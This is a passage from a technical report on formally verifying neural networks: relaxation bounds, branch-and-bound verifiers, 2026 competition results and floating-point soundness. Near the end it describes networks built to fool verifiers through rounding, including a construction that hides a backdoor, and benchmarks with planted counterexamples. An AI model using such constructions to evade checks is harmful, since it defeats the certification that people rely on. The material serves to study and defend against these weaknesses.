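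The fastest verifiers avoid both the search and the large matrix by relaxing each neuron separately. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that more computation does not eventually make these verifiers' bounds tight. They describe a family of methods that replace each activation function with a convex region between limits l and u. For a ReLU, the smallest such region is a triangle. Kolter and Wong's bound, Fast-Lin and CROWN all belong to this family, so none of them can be tighter than a linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron and the best limits the same relaxation can provide. Salman and colleagues call this tightest possible bound the convex relaxation barrier.

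Rewriting the problem as its dual does not get past the barrier. Salman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimum as the relaxed problem. Dvijotham and colleagues took the dual of the exact problem, which could have given a tighter bound, but for ReLUs and many other activation functions it gives the same value.

In the small network, for example, the limits of −2 and 2 on both pre-activations are already exact over the full input square, and the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3. No method in the family can therefore prove "y ≤ 2.5" without splitting the problem, although the true maximum is 2.

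To find out how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed the barrier for a range of networks. They solved linear programs for the upper and lower limits of every hidden neuron, and then one more for each wrong label. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster with 1,000 nodes. The table shows bounds on the adversarial error of MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. "Fast bound" is the method of Kolter and Wong, and "best linear bound" is the barrier.

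| Training | ε | Exact solver: lower to upper bound | Best linear bound | Fast bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against PGD | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On Kolter and Wong's bound | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On Kolter and Wong's bound | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network trained against PGD, the fast bound is at least 37 percentage points too high, and the best linear bound is only 10 points lower. The exact solver, limited to one hour per image, does much better but still leaves a wide range undecided.

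Salman and colleagues also bounded the distance to the nearest violation. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, PGD found violations at 1.5 to 5 times the distance the linear methods could certify. This is weaker evidence than the table, because they used only ten images per dataset, and part of the gap may come from PGD missing closer violations.

Methods outside this family can do better in several ways. Branching lowers the barrier with every split, because the limits are narrower in each case. The extra constraints of Anderson and colleagues still treat one neuron at a time, but they use the ranges of its individual inputs as well as the range of their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) takes a similar approach and reports a fast method that, without linking several neurons, beats the best possible linear bound from the triangle.

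Both semidefinite methods are also outside the family, which is why they could give y ≤ 2.41 for the small network. The same advantage appears on the 500-neuron network. Salman and colleagues list a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons whose clean error, PGD error and solver bounds match those of Raghunathan and colleagues' network. It is probably the same network, although they label it as trained against PGD. The first semidefinite method gave a bound of 34.77 per cent, compared with a best linear bound of 60.14 per cent for Salman and colleagues' network. Dathathri and colleagues' later linear program gave almost the same figure for Raghunathan and colleagues' network.

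The barrier matters much less for networks trained to suit the relaxation. At ε = 0.3, the best linear bound on the error of the network trained with Kolter and Wong's method is only 0.32 percentage points above the exact error, though that error is almost 60 per cent.

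## What has replaced the general-purpose solver, and how large a network can be checked now?

The strongest verifiers today get past the convex relaxation barrier by splitting the problem into cases, as a MILP solver does, but they run the search themselves. They compute fast linear bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and call a general-purpose solver mainly for smaller networks. In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier settled 94 per cent of 3,373 queries. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some far smaller networks were harder to verify.

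### One search behind several verifiers

MILP solvers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and discards every part whose relaxation rules out a violation. Reluplex and Planet, another verifier from 2017, grew out of satisfiability solving, which looks for values that make a set of logical conditions true. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed that both also use branch and bound.

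The verifiers differ in how they bound and split the parts. Reluplex uses a loose relaxation and splits the neurons whose values it has had to correct most often. Planet uses the tighter triangle relaxation but has no rule for choosing the next neuron. Both record combinations of on and off neurons that cannot lead to a counterexample and skip them later.

One can therefore improve the bounding and the splitting independently. Bunel and colleagues recomputed the bounds on all neurons for each new part, whereas Planet built its relaxation only once. They also split the input ranges instead of splitting on neurons. They chose which input to split by testing each one with Kolter and Wong's fast bound and keeping the split that most improved the overall bound.

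In the small network, we can prove "y ≤ 2.5" by splitting x1 and recomputing the limits each time:

| Range of x1 | Relaxed maximum of y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3 | split at 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 | discard |
| 0 to 1 | 2.67 | split at 0.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 | discard |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 | discard |

This takes five linear programs. Starting with x2 instead takes seven, because the relaxed maximum is 2.67 in both halves and each needs another split. Recomputing the limits is essential, because with the old limits of −2 and 2 the bound remains x1 + 2, which is 3 in any part that contains x1 = 1, however narrow.

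Bunel and colleagues tested their verifier on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using a single processor core. Reluplex settled 79 per cent of the properties within two hours each. Their best method settled 98 per cent within one hour, and matched Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. It took 1.81 seconds on each part of the problem, against 0.017 seconds for the mixed-integer verifier in the same test, but examined far fewer parts.

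Most of the improvement came from recomputing the limits and from the choice of split. Splitting inputs instead of neurons made little difference by itself. Splitting inputs is also impractical when there are many of them, since halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would create 2^784 parts. PyRAT, a current verifier, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

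### Bounding each input of a neuron separately

A tighter relaxation also reduces the number of splits. Anderson and colleagues tighten it by adding constraints that use the range of each input to a neuron.

Suppose that a neuron computes ReLU(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b). When the relaxed program lets a be a fraction, we can think of the neuron as a mixture that is on for a share a and off for the rest. Only the "on" share contributes to h. Its contribution from input i has two upper limits:

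- a times the largest possible value of wi·xi
- wi·xi minus (1 − a) times the smallest possible value of wi·xi

The second limit holds because the "off" share is at least (1 − a) times the smallest value. Adding one limit for each input, plus b·a for the bias, gives an upper limit on h. We can choose either limit for each input, so a neuron with n inputs has 2^n such constraints.

Choosing the first limit for every input gives h ≤ u·a, and choosing the second for every input gives h ≤ z − l(1 − a). These are the two upper constraints of Tjeng and colleagues, whose encoding leaves out all the mixed choices. For the first neuron of the small network, the four constraints are:

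h1 ≤ 2·a1

h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a1)

h1 ≤ 1 + x1

h1 ≤ 1 + x2

The last of these, together with h2 ≤ 1 − x2 for the second neuron, proves y ≤ 2 without any search, as we saw earlier.

A neuron connected to 784 pixels has about 10^236 constraints of this kind, far too many to list, so the solver starts with the usual encoding and adds others only when it needs them. After solving the relaxed program, it takes the smaller of the two limits for each input at the current solution and sums them. If the total is below the current value of h, the solution violates the constraint formed from those limits, and the solver adds that constraint and continues. Otherwise, the solution satisfies all 2^n constraints. This check takes time proportional to n, the number of inputs.

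In the small network, the relaxed maximum of 3 occurs at the input (1, 1) with h2 = 1 and a2 = 0.5. The smaller limits for the second neuron are 0.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. Their sum is 0, which is less than h2 = 1, so this point violates the corresponding constraint, h2 ≤ 1 − x2.

Anderson and colleagues report that a few rounds of this procedure sped up Gurobi by orders of magnitude on digit classifiers. The constraints are as tight as possible for a single neuron, but combining them does not usually give the tightest relaxation of the whole network.

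### Linear bounds with adjustable slopes

Even with better constraints, a MILP solver has to solve a linear program for every part of the search. α,β-CROWN replaces most of these programs with bound propagation, which needs little more than matrix multiplication. To get an upper bound on the violation, it works backwards from the output:

1. Write the violation as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
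2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with a straight line above its ReLU, and each output that has a negative weight with a line below it.
3. Replace each pre-activation with the weighted sum that defines it. The result is a linear expression in the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain. The maximum of a linear expression over a box follows directly from the signs of its coefficients.

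For the small network this gives y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, the same bound as the linear program gives. It is tighter than the bound from interval arithmetic because the two x2 terms cancel.

The line above an unstable ReLU is the upper side of the triangle. For the line below it, any h ≥ α·z with α between 0 and 1 is valid, and the choice of α affects the bound. The sum h1 + h2 has no negative weights, so to see the effect we bound the difference h1 − h2 instead. Using h1 ≤ (z1 + 2)/2 and h2 ≥ α·z2, we get:

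h1 − h2 ≤ 1 + (½ − α)·x1 + (½ + α)·x2

| α | Bound on h1 − h2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 |

The true maximum is 2, at the input (1, 1). If we start with α = 1, gradient steps reduce α, and the bound falls until α reaches 0.5. In a real network, every unstable neuron has its own slope, and the verifier adjusts them all together in the same way. It can stop at any time, because every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

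The β in the name refers to the multipliers that handle splits. When the search fixes a neuron as on, the ReLU becomes h = z, and the verifier also knows that z ≥ 0. Plain bound propagation would ignore this second fact. For example, suppose that the verifier needs a lower bound on y in the part where both neurons are on. There y = 2·x1, and its minimum over the whole square is −2. But both neurons are on only where x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are non-negative, so for any non-negative β1 and β2:

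y ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

The bound is −2 when both multipliers are 0 and −1 when both are 0.5. When both are 1, it is 0, the exact minimum. As in the dual methods, any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the same gradient steps can adjust both the slopes and the multipliers.

All parts of the search use the same weight matrices and differ only in their limits, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can bound many parts in one batch.

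### Getting more out of each bound

A verifier can also use the bounds it has computed to shrink the remaining problem. In the small network, y ≤ x1 + 2, so any violation of "y ≤ 2.5" must have x1 above 0.5. We can discard the rest of the square and recompute the limits for x1 between 0.5 and 1. The new upper bound on y is 2.4, which proves the claim without splitting.

This technique is called clipping, and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, works on the same principle. According to its description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, CORA repeatedly computes a tighter enclosure of the inputs that might still be unsafe, and it splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

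Discarded parts of the search can also provide new constraints. Suppose the search has ruled out violations where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. Every remaining violation then satisfies a1 + a2 − a3 ≤ 1. This constraint is a cutting plane, and it can tighten the bounds in other parts of the search. It is the counterpart of the impossible combinations that Reluplex and Planet record. α,β-CROWN can take cutting planes from a MILP solver or use BICCOS to infer them from the branch-and-bound search.

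Other recent work changes the order of the search. ACT, for example, uses ideas from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs, to decide which part to explore next.

### What remains for the MILP solver

α,β-CROWN still uses the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues on smaller networks. It computes the limits on the neurons by bound propagation with optimised slopes and passes the resulting mixed-integer program to Gurobi. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, runs its own search on a GPU and can hand individual parts to a MILP solver. The solver has therefore become one component of a larger program.

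Lomuscio's group also moved away from giving the whole network to a solver unchanged. Venus, the successor to NSVerify, looks for dependencies between neurons, where the state of one determines the state of another. In the small network, within the ball of radius 0.3 around (−0.5, 0), the first neuron is on only if x2 is above 0.2, and the second only if x2 is below −0.2. They can never both be on, so a verifier can add the constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 1 and skip one of the four cases.

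A specialised search is not always faster than a MILP solver. *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2021) extended Marabou, which implements the Reluplex algorithm, to find the worst violation instead of just any violation. In a comparison with MIPVerify, each tool did better on some of the problems.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

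Networks with fewer unstable neurons are easier to verify, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty on instability to the training loss. The product l·u of a neuron's lower and upper limits is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable, so penalising negative products pushes both limits to the same side of zero.

Making neurons stable restricts what the network can learn. If every neuron is stable over an input set, the whole network is linear there. For instance, if we add 2 to both pre-activations of the small network, both neurons are always on and y = 2·x1 + 4. Verifying this network takes no search, but it no longer has the flat region where y was 0. Too strong a penalty can therefore make a network less accurate.

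A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while the output stays the same for every input, which makes the same property harder to verify. The best two tools in the 2026 competition solved all 120 of its problems, some of which use the original networks, but PyRAT solved only 78 per cent.

The competition report also gives the accuracy and verifiability of specially trained networks. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent method that combines the loss under an attack with a loss from interval arithmetic, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

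| Images and ε | Network | Correct without any change | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

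Training a network to withstand larger input changes reduces its accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 network trained for ε = 8/255 is 26 percentage points less accurate than the one trained for ε = 2/255.

At ε = 2/255, the wide network appears less robust than the standard one, but the timeouts make this uncertain. If all the undecided images were robust, the wide network's share of robust images would be 74.6 per cent and the standard network's 72.6 per cent. The 2,994 timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing time.

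### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, has grown quickly. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 edition had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track. In 2026, 13 tools competed, and the main track had 24 benchmarks containing 467 networks. Each tool ran on a rented cloud computer, and most used one with a GPU that had 24 gigabytes of memory. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

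The table shows the main-track results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool included as a baseline.

| Tool | Properties proved | Properties disproved | Share settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
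| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then bound propagation, without any splitting. It found 85 per cent as many violations as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Part of the gap may come from running without a GPU. Even so, the comparison suggests that branch and bound helps mostly with proofs.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It combines most of the techniques described above, including a MILP solver, and gave no wrong answers.

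The organisers count an answer as wrong if a tool reports that a property holds when it doesn't, or reports a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate, which came last, had 955 wrong answers. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT correctly settled 89 per cent of the problems in one benchmark but scored zero on it because it gave 86 wrong answers.

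α,β-CROWN made its only mistake on SoundnessBench, a set of problems that its own team had designed to expose unsound verifiers. Some of these problems contain counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 violations there, and SuperSimple's attack found none.

A correct answer in the competition does not always come with a proof. SobolBox samples the network at many inputs and searches for its extreme outputs. If none of these outputs violates a property, it reports that the property holds. Its developer acknowledges that this method can miss violations, but SobolBox received credit for 204 properties that it reported as true.

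The winner's 94 per cent also depends on the choice of problems. Almost a third came from a single benchmark of small text classifiers, which α,β-CROWN solved completely, and without that benchmark its share falls to 91 per cent. Its team also proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, although for at least three of these it removed the images that basic bound propagation could verify. The competition allows participants to tune their tools, so a new user may get worse results on an unfamiliar network.

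### How large the networks were

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit (s) | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
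| TinyImageNet, photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. The computers were also much faster than the single core that Bunel and colleagues used, so better algorithms account for only part of the difference.

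VGG16, an image classifier, had the most parameters of any network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. But these properties range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to every pixel. When only a few pixels can change, most neurons probably stay stable, so a large network isn't necessarily hard to check.

Much smaller networks can be harder to check. The competition included 60 problems from Kaulen's six classifiers, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them and Vibecheck 33, while no other tool settled more than 20. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose neurons use the sign function. This function jumps between two values, whereas a ReLU is continuous.

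Another benchmark turns randomly generated 3-SAT problems into networks, much as the NP-hardness proof in the previous section does. Four tools solved all 100 problems, which had up to 100 variables, so random problems of this size are evidently easier than the worst case.

### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than the ReLU networks above. A transformer's attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and use softmax to turn scores into weights. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer linear program cannot represent either exactly. α,β-CROWN bounds these operations with linear functions and can split their input ranges in its search.

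The vision transformers in the competition classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, far fewer than usual, and their designers replaced the standard normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. The input sets are also small, because each colour value can change by at most 1/255, a single step on the scale from 0 to 255. The networks label only about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

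α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. This is not the share of all images that it could verify, because the designers had removed the images that were easy to prove robust and those for which an attack succeeded.

ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, but this result needs confirmation. The benchmark contains hardly any known violations, so a tool that always answered "the property holds" would also get a perfect score. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and settled only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems.

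The larger of these transformers has about 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, or 2.3 million times as many. The competition also includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some of which contain transformers, but those problems have only five inputs.

Three papers from 2026 deal with tightening bounds for transformers: *Vertex-Softmax*, *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. *ZonoGPT*, a preprint by NeuralSAT's developers, describes a method intended for large GPT models. NNV, another competitor, offers a statistical method that copes better with large networks, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

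### Why properties of language are hard to write down

A faster verifier would not be enough to prove that a chatbot is safe, because someone would still have to describe the allowed inputs and outputs mathematically. For images, a small range around each pixel's value is a reasonable description of small changes. Text has no obvious equivalent, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a paraphrase may share no words with the original.

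The safeNLP benchmark has two networks that classify sentences. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical queries. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated variants with the same meaning, either by changing characters or words or by having a language model rephrase the sentence. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, converted each variant into a list of numbers. The property requires the classifier to give the same label to every point in the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the variants.

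A proof covers every variant the designers generated, but another paraphrase may lie outside the box. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 violations in this benchmark may be impossible to produce with real text. The verified network has only 128 hidden neurons, and the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger.

The outputs cause a similar problem. One can use linear inequalities to specify which label a classifier must choose. But a chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. One could write inequalities on the scores for the next token, but they could not express "the answer contains no harmful medical advice".

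A second network could evaluate the output, as in the competition's benchmark for image generators. In it, one network generates a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the second network's estimates are wrong, the property can hold even though the car in the picture is too near or too far away. A network that evaluated a chatbot's answers could make similar errors.

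## Can the answer be trusted when computers round numbers?

A verifier can give a wrong answer even when the theory covers the network and the property, because the theory assumes exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti's reachability theorem applies to a network that computes with real numbers, but the solver rounds and accepts solutions that slightly violate a constraint. The deployed network also rounds, so its output depends on the order in which the software and hardware add the terms of each weighted sum.

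In double precision, the format that solvers normally use, a number has about 16 significant digits. This means 10^20 + 1 rounds to 10^20, so (10^20 + 1) − 10^20 gives 0. Reordering the sum as (10^20 − 10^20) + 1 gives 1. In most networks the numbers are much closer in size, so the order changes only the last few digits.

### What a solver accepts as a solution

The Gurobi solver's documentation page *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives two default tolerances. Gurobi treats a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by at most 0.000001, and treats a variable as a whole number if the nearest whole number is at most 0.00001 away. Both tolerances are absolute, so they stay the same whether a variable is in the thousandths or the millions.

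With a large M, the second tolerance can have a large effect. Take the small network with M = 1,000,000 and the input (−0.5, 0), where both neurons are off and y is 0. The constraint h ≤ M·a should force h to be 0 when a = 0. But the solver also accepts a = 0.00001, and then:

h ≤ 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10

Both neurons may now output 10, so the solver could report *y* = 20 as a counterexample to the true claim *y* ≤ 2.2. With Tjeng and colleagues' limits of −2 and 2, the same error in *a* would let *h* rise to only 0.00002. Tjeng and colleagues list speed and better numerical behaviour among the benefits of their encoding.

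A user can also lower the tolerance to a minimum of 10^−9, according to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol*. That would still leave a slack of 0.001 in this example, and very low values can make the solver much slower. The user can instead state the rule as an if–then constraint, as Fischetti and Jo did. Gurobi says this may be more accurate but often takes longer.

Tolerances only add solutions, so by themselves they can produce false violations but not false proofs. False proofs come from rounding inside the solver, which can make it discard a real solution. For example, Gurobi treats any coefficient smaller than 10^−13 as zero. Suppose a network computes y = 10^14 · ReLU(10^−14 · x1), which equals x1 when x1 is positive. If the solver drops the small weight, y is always 0, and the solver could certify "y ≤ 0.5" even though y is 1 when x1 is 1.

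The documentation also shows that the scale of the numbers can change the solver's answer. Gurobi's developers took a linear program with a known optimum and changed the units of its variables at random, by factors of up to 10^8. The problem was mathematically unchanged, but the solver stopped almost at once and reported that it was "infeasible or unbounded". A verifier that treated "infeasible" as "no violation exists" would have issued a false certificate.

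### Lomuscio and Maganti's slack terms

Lomuscio and Maganti were aware of the danger of false proofs. They warn that rounding could make an unsafe output look unreachable, and they loosen the links between layers to prevent this. Each neuron gets an extra variable e, which cannot be negative, and two of its four constraints become:

h ≥ z − e

h ≤ z + M(1 − a) + e

The other two constraints, h ≥ 0 and h ≤ M·a, stay the same. The solver minimises the sum of all the e variables instead of a constant, so it returns an exact solution if it can find one. A further constraint caps the sum at 0.000001. For networks with binary inputs, such as the Reuters classifier, Lomuscio and Maganti raised the cap to 0.0001 because of the techniques solvers use for such problems.

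The slack guards against false proofs. Every exact run of the network is still a solution, with all the e variables at zero, and runs with small errors are now solutions too. If the solver finds no solution, the forbidden outputs are unreachable even with errors up to the cap, assuming the solver itself makes no larger mistake.

However, the slack can introduce false violations. In the small network, suppose we ask for an output of at least 2.0000005. No input can produce this, because the true maximum is 2. But at (1, 0) the solver can set h1 to 1.0000005 with e = 0.0000005, which is within the cap. Later layers can magnify this error. If the next layer multiplied h1 by 1,000, a slack of 0.000001 could shift the output by 0.001.

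The cap is also small. Lomuscio and Maganti chose 0.000001 because it is about ten times the relative rounding error of single precision, the 32-bit format in which many networks run. But near 100, neighbouring 32-bit values are about 0.000008 apart, so rounding once can cause an error of 0.000004, four times the cap for the whole network. Some of the cart-pole controller's scores must be at least 50 in size, because the solver proved they differ by 100. The slack therefore allows for some rounding in the solver, but it doesn't cover all the rounding error the running controller might produce.

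It doesn't fix the problem with large M either. In the example with M = 1,000,000, the constraint h ≤ M·a allows an output of 10 without using any slack.

### Running the network on a counterexample

Running the network on the reported input exposes a false violation. For example, on the input (−0.5, 0), the network returns y = 0 instead of 20. If the claim is that no violation exists, running the network on more inputs can refute it but never confirm it.

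Even this check needs precise rules. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a counterexample to break the constraints by up to a small tolerance, and Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. In the small network, the claim "y ≤ 2.0001" is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, x1 could be 1.0001, and y would be 2.0002. One tool could then prove the claim while another disproved it, and both answers would count as correct.

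In 2026 the organisers therefore allowed no tolerance on the inputs. They ran every reported counterexample through a fixed version of the same software and checked the output. If the output missed the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not count the counterexample against a tool that had reported a proof. A borderline input may still violate the property on one computer and not on another.

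### Certificates for networks with violations

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for false certificates from MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng et al. They darkened each certified image until its certificate was only just valid. They then took the allowed input closest to a violation and made tiny random changes to it until the network, when run, gave a wrong label.

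They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network that differ only in how they compute the convolutions. The table gives the number of images for which the search found a violation that the verifier had ruled out.

| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
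| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, was the most vulnerable. Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the edge of what the verifier would certify, so this success rate does not apply to ordinary certificates. In every successful case, the correct label was ahead by at most 0.00032 before the random changes. Rounding is much less likely to matter for an ordinary image whose correct label has a clear lead.

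Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for ε = 0.09999 to allow for rounding errors. They argue that nobody has proved such a margin is large enough, and that a network's designer can scale its numbers to make rounding errors arbitrarily large.

CROWN, the incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its looser bounds acted as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard still built a network for which CROWN also gave a false certificate.

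Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network whose violation is not borderline. One of its neurons adds a huge number, subtracts it again, and then adds 1. As in the example with 10^20, the order of these steps determines whether rounding removes the 1. The network adds the 1 last, so it is kept and some inputs get the other label. A solver may change the order, lose the 1, and so miss the violation.

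They tried 8,500 versions of this network, and MIPVerify reported that no violation existed in any of them, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source GLPK. These certificates are wrong even if the network computes with exact arithmetic, whereas some of Jia and Rinard's certificates may have been right for exact arithmetic and wrong only for the network as it ran, with rounding.

Such a network is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, but someone could deliberately submit one to a certification body. Zombori and colleagues also showed that the trick can hide a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave when a particular pattern appears in the input. Very small random changes to the weights defeat this construction, but the researchers expect that others are possible.

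Verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly avoid this weakness of MILP solvers, but the deployed network can still differ from the exact one they verify. The 2025 study *No Soundness in the Real World* describes networks that behave as verified in exact arithmetic but swap their labels in a particular deployment. It reports that these networks provably mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

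### Hidden counterexamples and ordinary bugs

Verifiers can also issue false certificates for reasons other than rounding. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to give a wrong label at chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. They kept only the planted violations that both AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each failed to find. Any verifier that certified one of the remaining 206 cases had to be wrong.

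Three of the four verifiers tested gave false certificates. α,β-CROWN falsely certified 10 of the 206 cases when it split on neurons, and so did NeuralSAT. Both used the same library, which computed bounds on the assumption that the windows of an average-pooling layer never overlap. The windows did overlap in the networks with false certificates, so the bounds were wrong. The developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false certificates, 19 of them for vision transformers. Its developers suspected a fault in how it used Gurobi's quadratic solver, but nobody has found the exact cause.

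PyRAT gave no false certificates, but it found none of the planted violations. Exact arithmetic would not have fixed the pooling error, because the bounds were computed for the wrong network.

Zhou and colleagues included cases without planted violations in their benchmark so that developers couldn't assume every case had one. Kaulen and colleagues state that the 2025 competition version contained only cases with violations. A developer could therefore avoid penalties on this benchmark by never reporting a proof, so a result without penalties is weaker evidence than it seems.

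### Safer arithmetic

Outward rounding is the protection against rounding errors in the verifier that needs the least computation. It rounds upper limits up and lower limits down, so the computed range contains the exact one. MIPVerify rounds this way in its interval arithmetic, but the solver it then calls does not.

One can repair the solver's bound afterwards, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound in the dual problem. In the small network, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3 by adding h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2, each with a multiplier of 1. Suppose that the solver returns 0.999 for the first. Then 0.001·h1 is left over, and since h1 is at most 2:

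y ≤ 0.999 · (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 + 0.002 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 ≤ 3.001

The bound is slightly looser but still valid. Only this last calculation needs outward rounding, and the verifier must repeat it for each part of the search it discards.

To cover the deployed network as well, the verifier must widen every neuron's range by the largest rounding error possible there. For a sum of n products in single precision, this error is roughly at most n · 2^−24 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever order the computer adds them in. With 784 pixels and absolute values that add up to 50, the error is at most about 0.002. The true error is usually far smaller, so the wider range makes the bound looser than necessary.

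The formula also assumes that the computer adds up these products, which the Winograd method does not do. Jia and Rinard therefore want verifiers to state which implementations their guarantees cover. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a mixed-integer verifier intended to be sound for floating-point networks.

Exact arithmetic would remove the solver's rounding errors by storing every number as a fraction. But multiplying two 53-digit binary numbers can give one with 106 digits, and the numbers keep growing from layer to layer. Jia and Rinard doubted that exact MILP solvers would be fast enough for neural networks. The verifier would also have to compute the neurons' limits exactly, and the result would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered this.

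Another option is to restrict the network's weights and neuron outputs to multiples of a fixed fraction, such as 1/16. Every exact weighted sum without a bias is then a multiple of 1/256. As long as the computer's error stays below 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact value on any hardware. The network then computes exactly what the verifier assumes, but with coarser numbers. Jia and Rinard note that researchers had studied the training and verification of such networks much less than those of ordinary ones.

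### Proofs that another program checks

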